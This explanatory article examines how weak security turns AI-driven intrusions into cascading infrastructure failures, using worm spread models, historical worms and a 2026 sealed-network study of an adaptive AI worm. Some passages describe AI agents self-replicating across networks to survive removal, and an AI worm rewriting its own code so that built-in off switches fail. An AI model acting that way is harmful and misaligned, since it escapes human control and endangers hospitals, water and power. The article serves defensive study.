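# Weakly Secured Infrastructure and AI-Enabled Cascading Failures

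## What a cascading failure is, and the claim about weak security

A cascading failure is a failure in one part of a system that causes failures in others, so that the total damage far exceeds the first fault. Power engineers know the pattern from electrical grids: a line trips, its load shifts onto the neighbouring lines, and some of those trip too. Computer networks can fail this way as well, and most critical infrastructure now relies on them. (Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss endangers public safety or the economy, such as power, water, communications, hospitals and payments.)

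An AI system that breaks into a network, or breaks something by mistake, does its damage through computers that belong to other people, so the damage depends a good deal on how well those people have secured them. The claim about weak security is that this decides the outcome. The same AI-driven intrusion would end without serious harm in a well-secured network but stop hospitals or water pumps in a poorly secured one. Stated carefully, the claim is not a truism, and parts of it are open to dispute.

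### The basic terms, and a worm from 2017

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 involved no AI, but it illustrates most of the terms used here. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do. The US National Security Agency (NSA) knew about one in Microsoft Windows for years. It also had an exploit, which is a working method, usually code, for using a vulnerability. During those years the flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers could use it before there was a patch, a software change that removes a vulnerability.

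After hackers obtained the exploit, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch two months before WannaCry struck. WannaCry was a worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It spread among machines that still lacked the patch, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) therefore attribute the disaster to slow patching rather than to the zero-day. Losses exceeded $4 billion, while the attackers collected about $250,000.

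The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *vulnerability* to include weak security procedures and internal controls as well as bugs in code, so a guessable password counts. The machines at risk include programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The 2026 attacks on water systems involved PLCs.

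An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that, with this autonomy, an error or an adversary's manipulation can travel through an automated workflow.

### Three ways for many systems to fail at once

In contagion, one compromised machine attacks the next, as happened when WannaCry spread inside hospital networks. Whether the outbreak grows depends on the spread number, R, which is the average number of further machines that one compromised machine compromises before someone cleans or isolates it.

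A failure spreads through dependence when a service stops because its supplier stopped. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* gives the example of Change Healthcare, the largest US clearinghouse for medical bills. Hackers effectively shut it down in February 2024, and medical practices across the country had to borrow money to pay their staff.

In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw, and nothing spreads from one to the next. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an example. In January and February 2026, one attacker, or a very small group, used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS saw no exploitation of bugs in the firewalls. Their owners had left the administrator login open to the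 internet behind a weak password, and the attacker tried the same method on one firewall after another.

Real incidents mix dependence, contagion and common causes. *Investigation WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of 236 English hospital trusts and locked 37 of them out of their devices, so at least 44 were disrupted without being locked out. Some NHS bodies had shut down their email as a precaution. An unknown number could not reach records because they shared data or systems with an infected trust, which is dependence. The spread of the worm was contagion. The common cause was that every infected organisation had an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows.

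The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a compromised machine can reach only a few others, limits contagion. It doesn't help a clinic whose billing clearinghouse is down. A second clearinghouse would help, unless it runs the same flawed software as the first. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) divides failures slightly differently, into cascading, common-cause and independent failures. Its model of a cascade extends input-output analysis, the economists' method for tracing what each sector buys from the others, so it models dependence. Strictly speaking, a common-cause failure is not a cascade, but several hundred simultaneous first faults can start many cascades and overwhelm repair crews.

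### The argument, and how to test it

The argument runs like this. AI makes attempts cheap and numerous. An attempt does wide harm only if it gets in, spreads, hits something others rely on, and outlasts the repair. Security and design govern each of these steps. As a rough formula:

$$W = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $W$ is the expected number of wide failures, and each $p$ is the probability of passing one of the four steps, given that the attempt has passed the earlier ones. Some invented numbers show why people find this persuasive. If each probability is one in ten, 10,000 attempts produce one wide failure on average. If AI multiplies the attempts by a hundred, the average rises to 100. If moderate improvements at every step then cut each probability to a third, the average falls by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, to about 1.2,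 which nearly cancels the effect of the extra attempts.

The formula understates the risk in three ways. AI can raise the probabilities as well as the number of attempts, if it adapts to what it finds. Attempts against a shared flaw succeed or fail together, so an average doesn't show how bad the worst case is. And an attacker who starts with a company like Change Healthcare doesn't need to spread to other targets, because so many organizations already rely on the first one.

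Calling weak security a precondition means that it is necessary for a cascade but not sufficient. Many badly secured networks run for years without incident. One can test the claim on a given case by asking, at each step, whether the same AI action would have stopped if that step had been secured.

The role of weak security in the FortiGate break-ins is fairly clear, because the attacker left plans and notes on an open server and AWS read them. Closing the login page to the internet or requiring a second login factor would have been enough to keep the attacker out. Once inside, the attacker stole complete password databases from several organisations and went after backup servers, a common prelude to ransomware. But the attacker also recorded repeated failures where owners had patched a service or closed a port, and described key systems at one victim as "well-protected". The attacker then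 moved on to softer targets. AWS sells security services and has an interest in concluding that basic precautions work, but the attacker's notes support that conclusion here. The case also illustrates that weak security is not sufficient for a cascade, because the attacker got into 600 devices and AWS describes no cascade.

The test has to specify a measure that somebody could actually have taken beforehand. Otherwise "secured" just means "whatever would have stopped it", and the claim becomes true by definition. WannaCry meets this requirement because the patch existed, and the National Audit Office found that managing internet-facing firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations. With a true zero-day, the answer at the entry step may well be no, so the claim has to rest on the later steps. The test also concerns the same action, not the same attacker. When the FortiGate intruder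 gave up on one company and tried another, the first company's precautions had moved some of the harm elsewhere.

Some cascading failures have no attacker. In December 2022, a blizzard set off the collapse of Southwest Airlines' crew-scheduling system, and the airline cancelled more than 15,000 flights. Better security would not have helped. The argument therefore has to cover both security and design, because an argument about security alone would be false for accidents like this one, including some that AI agents could cause.

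### Why weak networks mostly stay up

If so much infrastructure is poorly secured, it should fail more often than it does. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman offered one explanation in a guest piece published in early 2024 by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. He argued that infrastructure keeps running mainly because potential attackers hold back, and much less because it is secure. He calls this a "cyberattack overhang". The states that could do the damage fear the consequences. AI may give similar abilities to groups with less to lose, and the threat of retaliation may not restrain them because it is hard to prove who carried out a cyberattack.

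The best evidence for the overhang is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that US agencies say was preparing for disruptive attacks on American infrastructure. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* reports that the intruders had access to the industrial network of a small power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for nearly a year. They sought operating procedures and the layout of the grid, and did not cause a blackout. This is good evidence that they were keeping access for later use, but weaker evidence that they could have caused a large outage, since blacking out a region would take much more than access to one small utility. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the overhang idea and links AI attacks to cascading failures, but it cites Newman for the link, so it is hardly independent support.

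Murphy and Stone have a rival explanation, which is that skilled attackers are scarce. Before AI, most stages of an attack needed a trained person, and many people with the training could earn a comfortable living legally. Attackers therefore picked profitable targets, and the many badly defended organisations escaped notice. In a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Against the restraint view, they argue that as attacks get cheaper, more people would have to hold back at once, and that attackers are bad at predicting damage anyway. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, said it had not intended to cause shortages.

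Both explanations can be true, since restraint fits governments and scarce labour fits criminals. But they imply different effects from AI. If labour was the limit, cheap AI lifts it right away. If restraint was the limit, AI matters once it reaches people who have no such restraint, or once it sets off a failure by accident. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, raised the possibility of an accident in Axios' *The Big One* (2026). A state already inside food or water systems, he suggested, might lose control of an AI agent and trigger an outage it never wanted.

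*Staring Down the Digital Fulda Gap* (2021) is more sceptical, arguing that attackers have little to gain because attacks on general infrastructure serve an adversary's strategy poorly and may stiffen the population's will to resist. It adds that no adversary has the capacity to hit all 16 sectors that the US government counts as critical. The argument about capacity is weaker now, because AI supplies that capacity, but the argument about motive holds up better. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, likewise told Axios to expect an attack on a few targets or one industry, because using one's best weapons on everything makes no sense. However, neither the paper nor Mandia is describing attacks that have wider effects than the attacker intended, as the one on Colonial Pipeline did.

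### Military AI cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), two researchers at the Australian National University, give the most detailed version of the accident scenario in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They consider AI agents that plan and carry out a state's cyber operations with no human in the loop. They had no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They went through the standard seven stages of a cyberattack, from scouting the target to the final damage, and found existing AI tools for every stage except the last, where the agent must decide by itself what to do with its access.

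Dubber and Lazar's argument for catastrophe has two parts. First, states want leverage over their rivals, so they will build these agents to attack electricity, fuel and water, and because they are racing each other, they will deploy them before testing them properly. Second, unlike a runaway drone, which needs fuel and ammunition, a software agent can copy itself. It could scatter copies, or pieces of its model, over many machines in many countries and rebuild itself from any that defenders missed. Dubber and Lazar concede that running a large model in pieces over unreliable connections is slow and awkward, but treat this as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve in a few years.

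They respond to three objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too brittle. They reply that network traffic is far easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya, another 2017 worm, did more than $14 billion of damage with no ability to adapt. The second is that defenders would notice such large files being moved. They list breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks without timely detection. The third is that a treaty could work. They doubt this because nobody can verify a treaty without disclosing exploits, and because leaked code spreads in a way that uranium does not.

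The first two replies are evidence about the networks. WannaCry shows how far crude code can spread among unpatched machines, but is little evidence of whether an AI agent would be robust. The undetected transfers show that nobody was watching. Every copy of a runaway agent needs to run on a computer that somebody failed to secure. So the scenario depends on weak security even more than its authors' emphasis on geopolitics suggests, and their remedies reflect this: segmentation, manual controls that work when the network is down, and paper or offline backups. They admit that little of this is new.

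### Skill and ability

Concerns about military agents focus on states, but AI also extends what everyone else can do. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published in July 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that AI is quickly widening the gap between what people can do and what they have the skill to do. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Whether or not that was true, it took skill. Later, "script kiddies" ran tools that others had written, with very little understanding of their own. Schneier is concerned partly because the long training that teaches doctors how to poison people and engineers how to blow up bridges also gives them a professional ethic. People who get such abilities from a machine miss both the training and the ethic.

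This gives the overhang argument the reason it needs to expect restraint to run out. Schneier doubts that AI companies' safeguards will prevent misuse for long. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control, will circulate without safeguards. Developers cannot simply remove the dangerous knowledge, because finding and fixing vulnerabilities requires the knowledge an attacker needs. Schneier considers small open models, especially several working together, equal to the leading commercial ones, but the argument only requires them to be good enough to attack the available targets.

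The FortiGate intruder is a fair example of ability without skill, and in early 2026 that ability had limits. AWS found that the intruder could not compile custom exploits, debug a failed attack or improvise when the AI's plan did not match the network. Better models will do more of this without help, and Schneier wrote in July that most current systems can already carry out attacks with minimal prompting. It is uncertain how long ordinary precautions will keep working against these systems.

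Official advice still relies on them for now. Schneier was responding to the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), in which the cyber security agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told organisations to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for a breach. The agencies concede that "these actions are not new". Schneier notes that people were already discussing such measures at the 1998 Senate hearing, which is some reason to doubt that another warning will lead organisations to carry them out.

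## How an intrusion spreads from one machine to the next

The FortiGate intruder had to attack every firewall from outside. With a worm, infected machines attack others, so the attacker's own effort soon has little effect on the spread. The spread then depends on how many machines each copy can reach and how many of those have a flaw it can use. The people who run the networks largely determine both.

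### The logistic model

The standard model of a worm comes from three security researchers, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*. They built it to explain Code Red, which swept through web servers running Microsoft's IIS software in July 2001. Let $a$ be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. Let $K$ be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when nearly all of them are still clean. If each copy picks its targets at random, then

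$$\frac{da}{dt} = K \, a \, (1-a)$$

The left side is the rate at which the infected share grows. The factor $a$ appears because every infected machine searches for victims, so twice as many infected machines find victims twice as fast. The factor $1-a$ is the share still clean. As it shrinks, more of the worm's attempts land on machines that are already infected, and once half are infected, each copy finds new victims at half its original rate.

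The solution is the logistic curve, which also describes epidemics in a closed population:

$$a = \frac{e^{K(t-T)}}{1+e^{K(t-T)}}$$

Here $T$ is the moment when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. The curve is S-shaped. It rises exponentially long before $T$, is steepest around $T$, and then flattens as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines to infect.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the hourly number of Code Red probes arriving at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, on 19 July 2001. They got $K = 1.8$, so early on each infected server found about 1.8 others per hour. At that rate the worm takes about two and a half hours to go from 0.01% of the vulnerable machines to 1%, and someone who first notices it at that point has only about another two and a half hours before it reaches half of them.

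An attacker can also avoid a worm's slow early spread by collecting a list of probably vulnerable machines in advance. Staniford and colleagues described a worm that carries a list of 10,000 to 50,000 such machines. Each copy passes half of its list to the next machine it infects, so the worm gets through the whole list within seconds. It then searches for more machines at random.

$K$ can be checked without fitting a curve, because it should equal the number of addresses a copy tries per hour times the share of addresses that are vulnerable. About 360,000 machines were vulnerable to Code Red, out of roughly 4.3 billion possible internet addresses, or 0.0084%. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi) uses a rate of 6 scans per second, or 21,600 an hour, which gives $K = 1.8$, exactly the fitted value. The match is partly luck, because *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon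 and claffy) reports about 11 probes per second from each infected machine, based on probes recorded in a large block of internet addresses, and that rate would give 3.3. The model gets the shape and rough speed of the spread right, but it shouldn't be relied on for much more.

### When an outbreak grows and when it dies

In the logistic model nobody ever cleans a machine, so every worm eventually wins. Suppose instead that people clean or isolate infected machines at a rate $\mu$, which means that a machine stays infectious for $1/\mu$ hours on average. At the start, when $1-a$ is close to 1, the equation becomes

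$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx (K-\mu)\,a$$

An infected machine infects $K$ others per hour for $1/\mu$ hours before somebody removes it, so it infects $K/\mu$ machines in total. This ratio is the spread number, $R$. The outbreak grows if $K$ is larger than $\mu$ and shrinks if it is smaller.

$K$ itself has two parts, namely how many machines a copy contacts per hour and what share of those it can exploit. Multiply the hourly contacts by the hours until removal and the result is $n$, the number of machines one infected machine reaches before it is removed. With $v$ for the share of those that it can exploit,

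$$R = n \times v$$

A worm's speed alone does not determine $R$. A slow worm that nobody notices for a month can have a higher $R$ than a fast one whose infected machines are unplugged within the hour. In *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) modeled worms with a dormant state, in which an infected machine stops attacking for a while and later resumes. They found that the pauses delay the outbreak, but $R$ is still the infection rate divided by the recovery rate.

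A worm with $n = 20$ that can exploit 4% of the machines it reaches has $R = 20 \times 0.04 = 0.8$, so the outbreak dies out. One infected machine leads on average to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and so on, for a total of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ including the first. If the worm can exploit 10%, $R = 2$, and the number of newly infected machines doubles on average each generation, reaching about a thousand in the tenth generation after the first. The worm and the defenders' reaction time are the same in both cases, so the outbreak grows in the second only because six more machines in every hundred have the flaw.

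These are averages, and chance matters a lot while few machines are infected. Sellke and colleagues treated the early outbreak as a family tree in which each infected machine has a random number of "offspring". They proved that the worm is certain to die out if and only if $R$ is at most 1. Above 1, it can still die out by itself if the first few copies happen to find no machine to infect. For $n = 20$ and $v = 10\%$, their method gives an 18% chance of this for an outbreak starting from one machine. When $R$ is below 1, an outbreak can still grow much larger than average before it dies out. With ten machines infected at the start and $R = 0.83$, the average Code Red outbreak in their model ends at 58 machines, but one simulated run reached about 300.

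The formula also tells defenders how much patching is enough. If owners patch a share $f$ of the vulnerable machines before the worm arrives, $R$ falls to $R(1-f)$, which is below 1 when

$$f > 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

For $R = 2$, defenders must patch just over half of the vulnerable machines, which takes $v$ from 10% to just under 5%. For $R = 5$ they must patch just over 80%, and for $R = 10$ just over 90%. They never have to patch every machine, but they must patch most of the vulnerable ones if a worm reaches many machines. Alternatively, they can lower $n$ by isolating infected machines sooner or by segmenting the network.

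### Code Red and Slammer

The first version of Code Red, in mid-July 2001, spread slowly because a bug made every copy use the same supposedly random list of addresses, so the copies kept attacking the same machines. A corrected version appeared on 19 July. Moore and colleagues counted more than 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new infections a minute. The worm stopped at midnight UTC only because it was programmed to. Microsoft had released the patch on 26 June, 23 days before the corrected version appeared.

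The worm was programmed to become active again on 1 August, and the press covered this widely. Every day from 24 July, Moore and colleagues picked 10,000 of the originally infected machines at random and tested whether they were still vulnerable. In the last week of July, the patched share grew by only about 1.5% a day. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. Patching also varied widely between countries. By 14 August, owners in the United Kingdom had patched 66% of the infected machines, while owners in China had patched 13%.

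Staniford and colleagues had used the worm's speed to estimate how many vulnerable machines had been fixed. On 1 August they measured $K = 0.7$ instead of 1.8. Since the code was unchanged, they concluded that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level, so more than half had been fixed. The direct survey had found only 32%. Perhaps some owners had switched off or shielded their servers without patching them, or perhaps $K$ measures $v$ less accurately than the neat curve suggests.

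Many of the owners probably didn't know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about 8 am local time and fell in the evening, which is odd for web servers. Moore and colleagues suspected that these were office desktops on which Windows was running a web server without the user's knowledge, and an inventory of servers would have missed such machines.

The Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which a patch had been available for about six months. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected at least 75,000 machines, and more than 90% of all vulnerable ones within ten minutes. The same team's first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes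 for the Code Red worm.

Slammer spread faster than Code Red because it fit in a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send to one address after another without waiting for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, and most addresses never answered. Early in the outbreak, a machine infected with Slammer sent about 4,000 packets a second on average.

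The faster a worm scans, the less time defenders have to isolate an infected machine. Sellke and colleagues calculated that Code Red would have died out if each infected machine had made fewer than 11,930 scans, and Slammer if each had made fewer than 35,791. That gave defenders 33 minutes to isolate a machine infected with Code Red, which scanned 6 times a second, but only 9 seconds for one infected with Slammer, which scanned 4,000 times a second. Many networks were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could.

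Slammer had no harmful payload, but its traffic alone caused cancelled flights and cash machine failures, and knocked out data-entry terminals at the 911 emergency centre in Bellevue, Washington. The traffic also slowed the worm's own spread. Moore and colleagues found that the infection followed the logistic curve closely for about three minutes, until the copies filled the available bandwidth and began competing for it.

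### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry spread in May 2017, two months after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited, and infected more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. It tried random internet addresses as well as machines on the same local network, so one infected computer could lead to the loss of every computer in a hospital.

WannaCry also had an off switch. Each copy first tried to contact a certain web domain and shut down if it got a response. A security researcher registered the domain on the first day, which cut $n$ to almost zero for every new copy that could reach it. This was lucky, and defenders cannot count on the next worm having such a switch.

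Chernikova and colleagues later released WannaCry inside a sealed network of 51 virtual machines, all running a version of Windows with the flaw. They tested 15 settings for how many scans it made at once and how long it waited between them. It infected only 14% to 29% of the machines it contacted. The researchers suggest that some machines may have been immune for other reasons. Whatever the reason, $v$ can be well below the share of machines without the patch, so an estimate of $R$ based on missing patches alone may be too high.

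With NotPetya the error went the other way. It struck in June 2017 and used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, so the patch had been available for more than three months, and WannaCry had made it widely known. But NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. On a network where one administrator's password opened every computer, it could take over fully patched machines. For such a worm, $v$ depends on how people manage passwords as much as on how fast they patch. Dubber and Lazar's figure of over $14 billion in damage covers both 2017 worms. Murphy and Stone put WannaCry's damage at somewhat more than $4 billion, so most of the total seems to be NotPetya's.

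### Where even mixing fails

The formulas above assume even mixing, meaning that every infected machine is equally likely to reach any other machine. This is reasonable inside a single local network, where any machine can scan all the rest, and for a worm that picks internet addresses at random, but it fails in most other settings.

Real networks have hubs, such as a file server that every desktop uses. For a network of any shape, Chernikova and colleagues derived a different condition under which an outbreak stays contained:

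$$\lambda \times \frac{\beta}{\mu} \le 1$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that an infected machine infects a given neighbour in one time step, and $\mu$ is the chance that someone cleans it in that step. The new term $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection table, a grid with a 1 wherever two machines communicate and a 0 elsewhere. It works as an effective number of contacts. If every machine has exactly ten neighbours, $\lambda$ is 10. If one server is connected to 100 desktops that don't communicate with each other, the average machine has about two connections, but $\lambda$ is the square root of 100, again 10. Using the average in the formula would underestimate the danger fivefold, because nearly all the risk runs through the server.

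Worms can also favour nearby machines. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw in August 2001, sent only one attempt in eight to a random internet address. It aimed the rest at addresses similar to its host's, where it was likely to find machines that the same people had set up in the same way. If most of the vulnerable machines in the example with $n = 20$ and $v = 4\%$ sit in a few companies that never patch, a copy that tries 20 random addresses still has $R = 0.8$, but one that tries 20 neighbours inside one of those companies has an $R$ of nearly 20 until it runs out of neighbours. The outbreak may die out across the internet as a whole, as the average $R$ of 0.8 implies, but the company loses all its computers.

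A firewall at the edge of a network gives only limited protection. Nimda, a worm that appeared in September 2001, spread in at least five ways, including through email and shared folders. Many firewalls let email through and left the filtering to mail servers, which could not detect the worm in its first hours. Once inside, the worm could reach machines that had relied on the firewall for protection.

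### Identical software

A worm's exploit works on a particular piece of software, so $v$ cannot be larger than the share of machines running it. If everyone runs the same product, that limit disappears. This is called the monoculture argument, after fields planted with a single crop. Its best-known statement is *CyberInsecurity*, by Geer, Pfleeger, Schneier and four colleagues (2003), which the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US trade group, published eight months after Slammer. The report blamed the internet's fragility on the complexity of Microsoft's code and on Microsoft's dominance, because a single flaw in a system that most computers run exposes most computers.

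Daniel Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @stake after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Three years later Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to protect against worms, and Geer spoke of "total vindication". Scrambling arranges a program's parts differently in each computer's memory, so an exploit that depends on finding something in a fixed place will fail on most machines, even though they all run the same product.

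The arithmetic supports Geer and colleagues up to a point. If one product runs on 90% of machines and owners have patched half of them, $v$ is 45%, and each copy of a worm has to reach only three machines for the worm to spread. If three unrelated products split the same market evenly, $v$ falls to 15% and each copy has to reach seven machines, but a worm with $n = 20$ would still spread easily.

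Slammer is an awkward case for the argument that diversity limits a worm's spread. Its victims made up less than 0.002% of internet addresses, which is far from a monoculture. But a machine that kept up the worm's early pace for ten minutes would try 2.4 million addresses, which gives an $R$ of about 42. When $n$ is that large, a worm can spread even if it targets rare software. Moore and colleagues drew the same conclusion, warning that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour. Diversity protects best when $n$ is small, as it is for a worm that has to spread through an office network.

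Software diversity doesn't always help. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) simulated a company network of 2,003 computers in ten sections. An attacker enters from the internet, takes control of some programs and moves on to other computers through whatever flaws it has exploits for. The study varied how many independent versions of each program were in use, how likely each version was to contain a flaw, and how many of the flaws the attacker could exploit, then counted the compromised programs.

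Software quality mattered more than variety. When half of the computers switched from an operating system with a 20% chance of a flaw in each component to one with a 40% chance, the network became more diverse, but the share of compromised applications rose from 37% to 45%. Using ten mediocre versions of each piece of software led to one and a half times as much damage as using a single good one. This matters in practice because a company or government that pays for ten versions of a program has less to spend on each.

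If all the versions are equally good, the result depends on the attacker's supply of exploits. In one set of runs, the attacker had exploits for a fixed fraction of all flaws. Ten versions contain ten times as many flaws, so the attacker's supply grew tenfold and the average damage stayed the same. But with a single version, one additional exploit could suddenly bring down a large part of the network, whereas with ten the damage grew gradually. For critical infrastructure, more gradual damage may be worth paying for even if the average stays the same, because ten small failures are easier to repair than one that takes everything down.

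In another set, the attacker had only two exploits per program. Having up to ten versions of a program made no significant difference, because each version had a 20% chance of a flaw, so ten versions contained two flaws on average and the attacker could exploit both. With more than ten, the attacker lacked exploits for some flawed versions and damage fell, though adding versions helped less after about 60. But few real products have more than a handful of serious competitors. The protection also depends on exploits being scarce, and AI-driven worms that can write their own would make them less scarce.

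Chen and colleagues report that diversifying applications, libraries and operating systems together cut the damage by 39% compared with a monoculture. In that experiment, however, they gave the diversified versions half the chance of a flaw and let the attacker exploit every flaw. They had already found that variety alone doesn't change the average damage from such an attacker, so the 39% reduction comes from the software having fewer flaws. Earlier studies they cite also showed that programmers working independently tend to make the same mistakes, which can let one exploit work on several versions. The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the simulated network is invented and nobody in it detects the attack and responds, but the reasons behind them are simple enough to hold more generally.

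*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (Chen, Cam and Xu, 2021) simulates defenders who swap programs for other versions during an attack. Swapping on a fixed schedule improved security only when defenders did it widely and very often, at a high running cost. Swapping in response to a detected attack slowed the attacker much more in most settings. However, this requires someone to notice the attack in time, which nobody did with Slammer.

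## Attackers and worms that adapt to each target

Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry carried fixed exploits, so a machine without the flaws they targeted was safe from every copy. Nimda had at least five ways of spreading, but these were fixed too. An AI agent can examine each machine it reaches and work out an attack suited to that machine. In the formula $R = n \times v$, this raises $v$, the share of the machines reached that the worm can exploit.

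### What adaptation does to the spread number

In the earlier example, a worm reached 20 machines before removal and could exploit 4% of them, so $R$ was 0.8 and the outbreak died out. If an adaptive worm also reaches 20 machines but can exploit 40% of them, then

$$R = 20 \times 0.40 = 8$$

One infected machine leads on average to 8 more, then 64, then 512, until the worm runs short of clean machines.

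Nobody's security has to get worse for $v$ to rise tenfold, because an attacker needs only one weakness per machine. Imagine 13 different weaknesses, each present on 4% of machines and independent of the others. A worm with an exploit for one of them has $v = 4\%$. A worm that can use any of them fails only on machines that have none, which gives

$$v = 1 - 0.96^{13} \approx 41\%$$

Patching then loses much of its force. If owners fix the simple worm's one flaw everywhere, they end the outbreak. If they fix one of the adaptive worm's 13 flaws everywhere, $v$ falls from 41% to 39% and $R$ from 8.2 to 7.7. They would have to eliminate 12 of the 13 to bring $R$ below 1. (Real weaknesses tend to cluster on neglected machines, so the same 13 would give a lower $v$ overall and a much higher one inside badly run networks.)

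But adapting takes time, and an agent that has to study every target may reach fewer machines before somebody notices it. If $n$ falls from 20 to 2 while $v$ rises from 4% to 40%, $R$ is 0.8 again. Adapting therefore helps the attacker only if $v$ rises by a larger factor than $n$ falls.

### An AI worm in a sealed network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from the University of Toronto, reports the first measurements of such a worm. The team built the worm around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They did not train the model further, but they wrote software to organise its work and have withheld the details. They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Each time, it started on one machine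 with no knowledge of the network, and nobody steered it afterwards.

The network imitated a company's, with Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and small devices such as cameras and printers. Every machine had at least one weakness of a kind that attackers exploit in practice. Some were known software flaws, including the Windows flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited. Others were default passwords or careless configurations, which have no patch.

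On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access on 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. It needed about five days to reach half the machines. The paper also says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities.

The worm found the weakness in 82% of its attempts but gained administrator access in only 44%, mostly because the attack code it wrote contained mistakes. But a machine that resisted one copy could be attacked again by another. If second attempts succeeded as often as first ones, two per machine would compromise $1 - 0.56^2 = 69\%$ of machines. Some machines stayed difficult, though, and growth slowed as the worm was left with those. Even so, $v$ rises the longer a worm like this is left alone.

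Variety in software gave little protection because the worm could make its own exploits. The network mixed several kinds of Linux with three generations of Windows Server, which would have confined a worm with a single exploit to a few machines. The simulations by Chen and colleagues had suggested that variety helps only while exploits are scarce.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm looked up published information about them during the run and gained administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts. It did not discover the flaws itself, and for two of them it had a public document with instructions. Still, a worm that can do this can break into machines even after their owners patch the flaws known at its release.

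Defenders were lucky that WannaCry had an off switch, and a switch built into an AI worm might not last. In an experiment by Guan and colleagues, an AI worm rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts. The researchers had put all their containment outside the machines the worm could control because they did not trust software inside those machines to contain it.

### How far the result carries over to real networks

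The experimental conditions favored the worm. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software, active firewall or security team. Because nobody removed infected machines, any worm that worked at all would keep spreading, so the experiment cannot give a value for $R$.

The worm copied itself to 62% of machines that all had a weakness. If only a share $s$ of the machines in a real network has a weakness that the worm can use, then $v$ after a week is roughly $0.62 \times s$, and the 40% in the example requires $s$ to be about 65%. Few businesses in Murphy and Stone's UK survey had a policy of prompt updates, so networks this poorly secured may well exist, but nobody has measured $s$ for an attacker of this kind.

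The worm's speed is harder to interpret. Guan and colleagues saw roughly linear growth from the start, rather than the early exponential growth that the logistic model predicts. A likely reason is that all 15 runs shared a pool of 30 GPUs, which limited each run to about ten simultaneous requests to the AI model, however many machines it had infected. New copies extended the worm's reach but added no computing power. Slammer hit a similar limit when its copies filled the available bandwidth.

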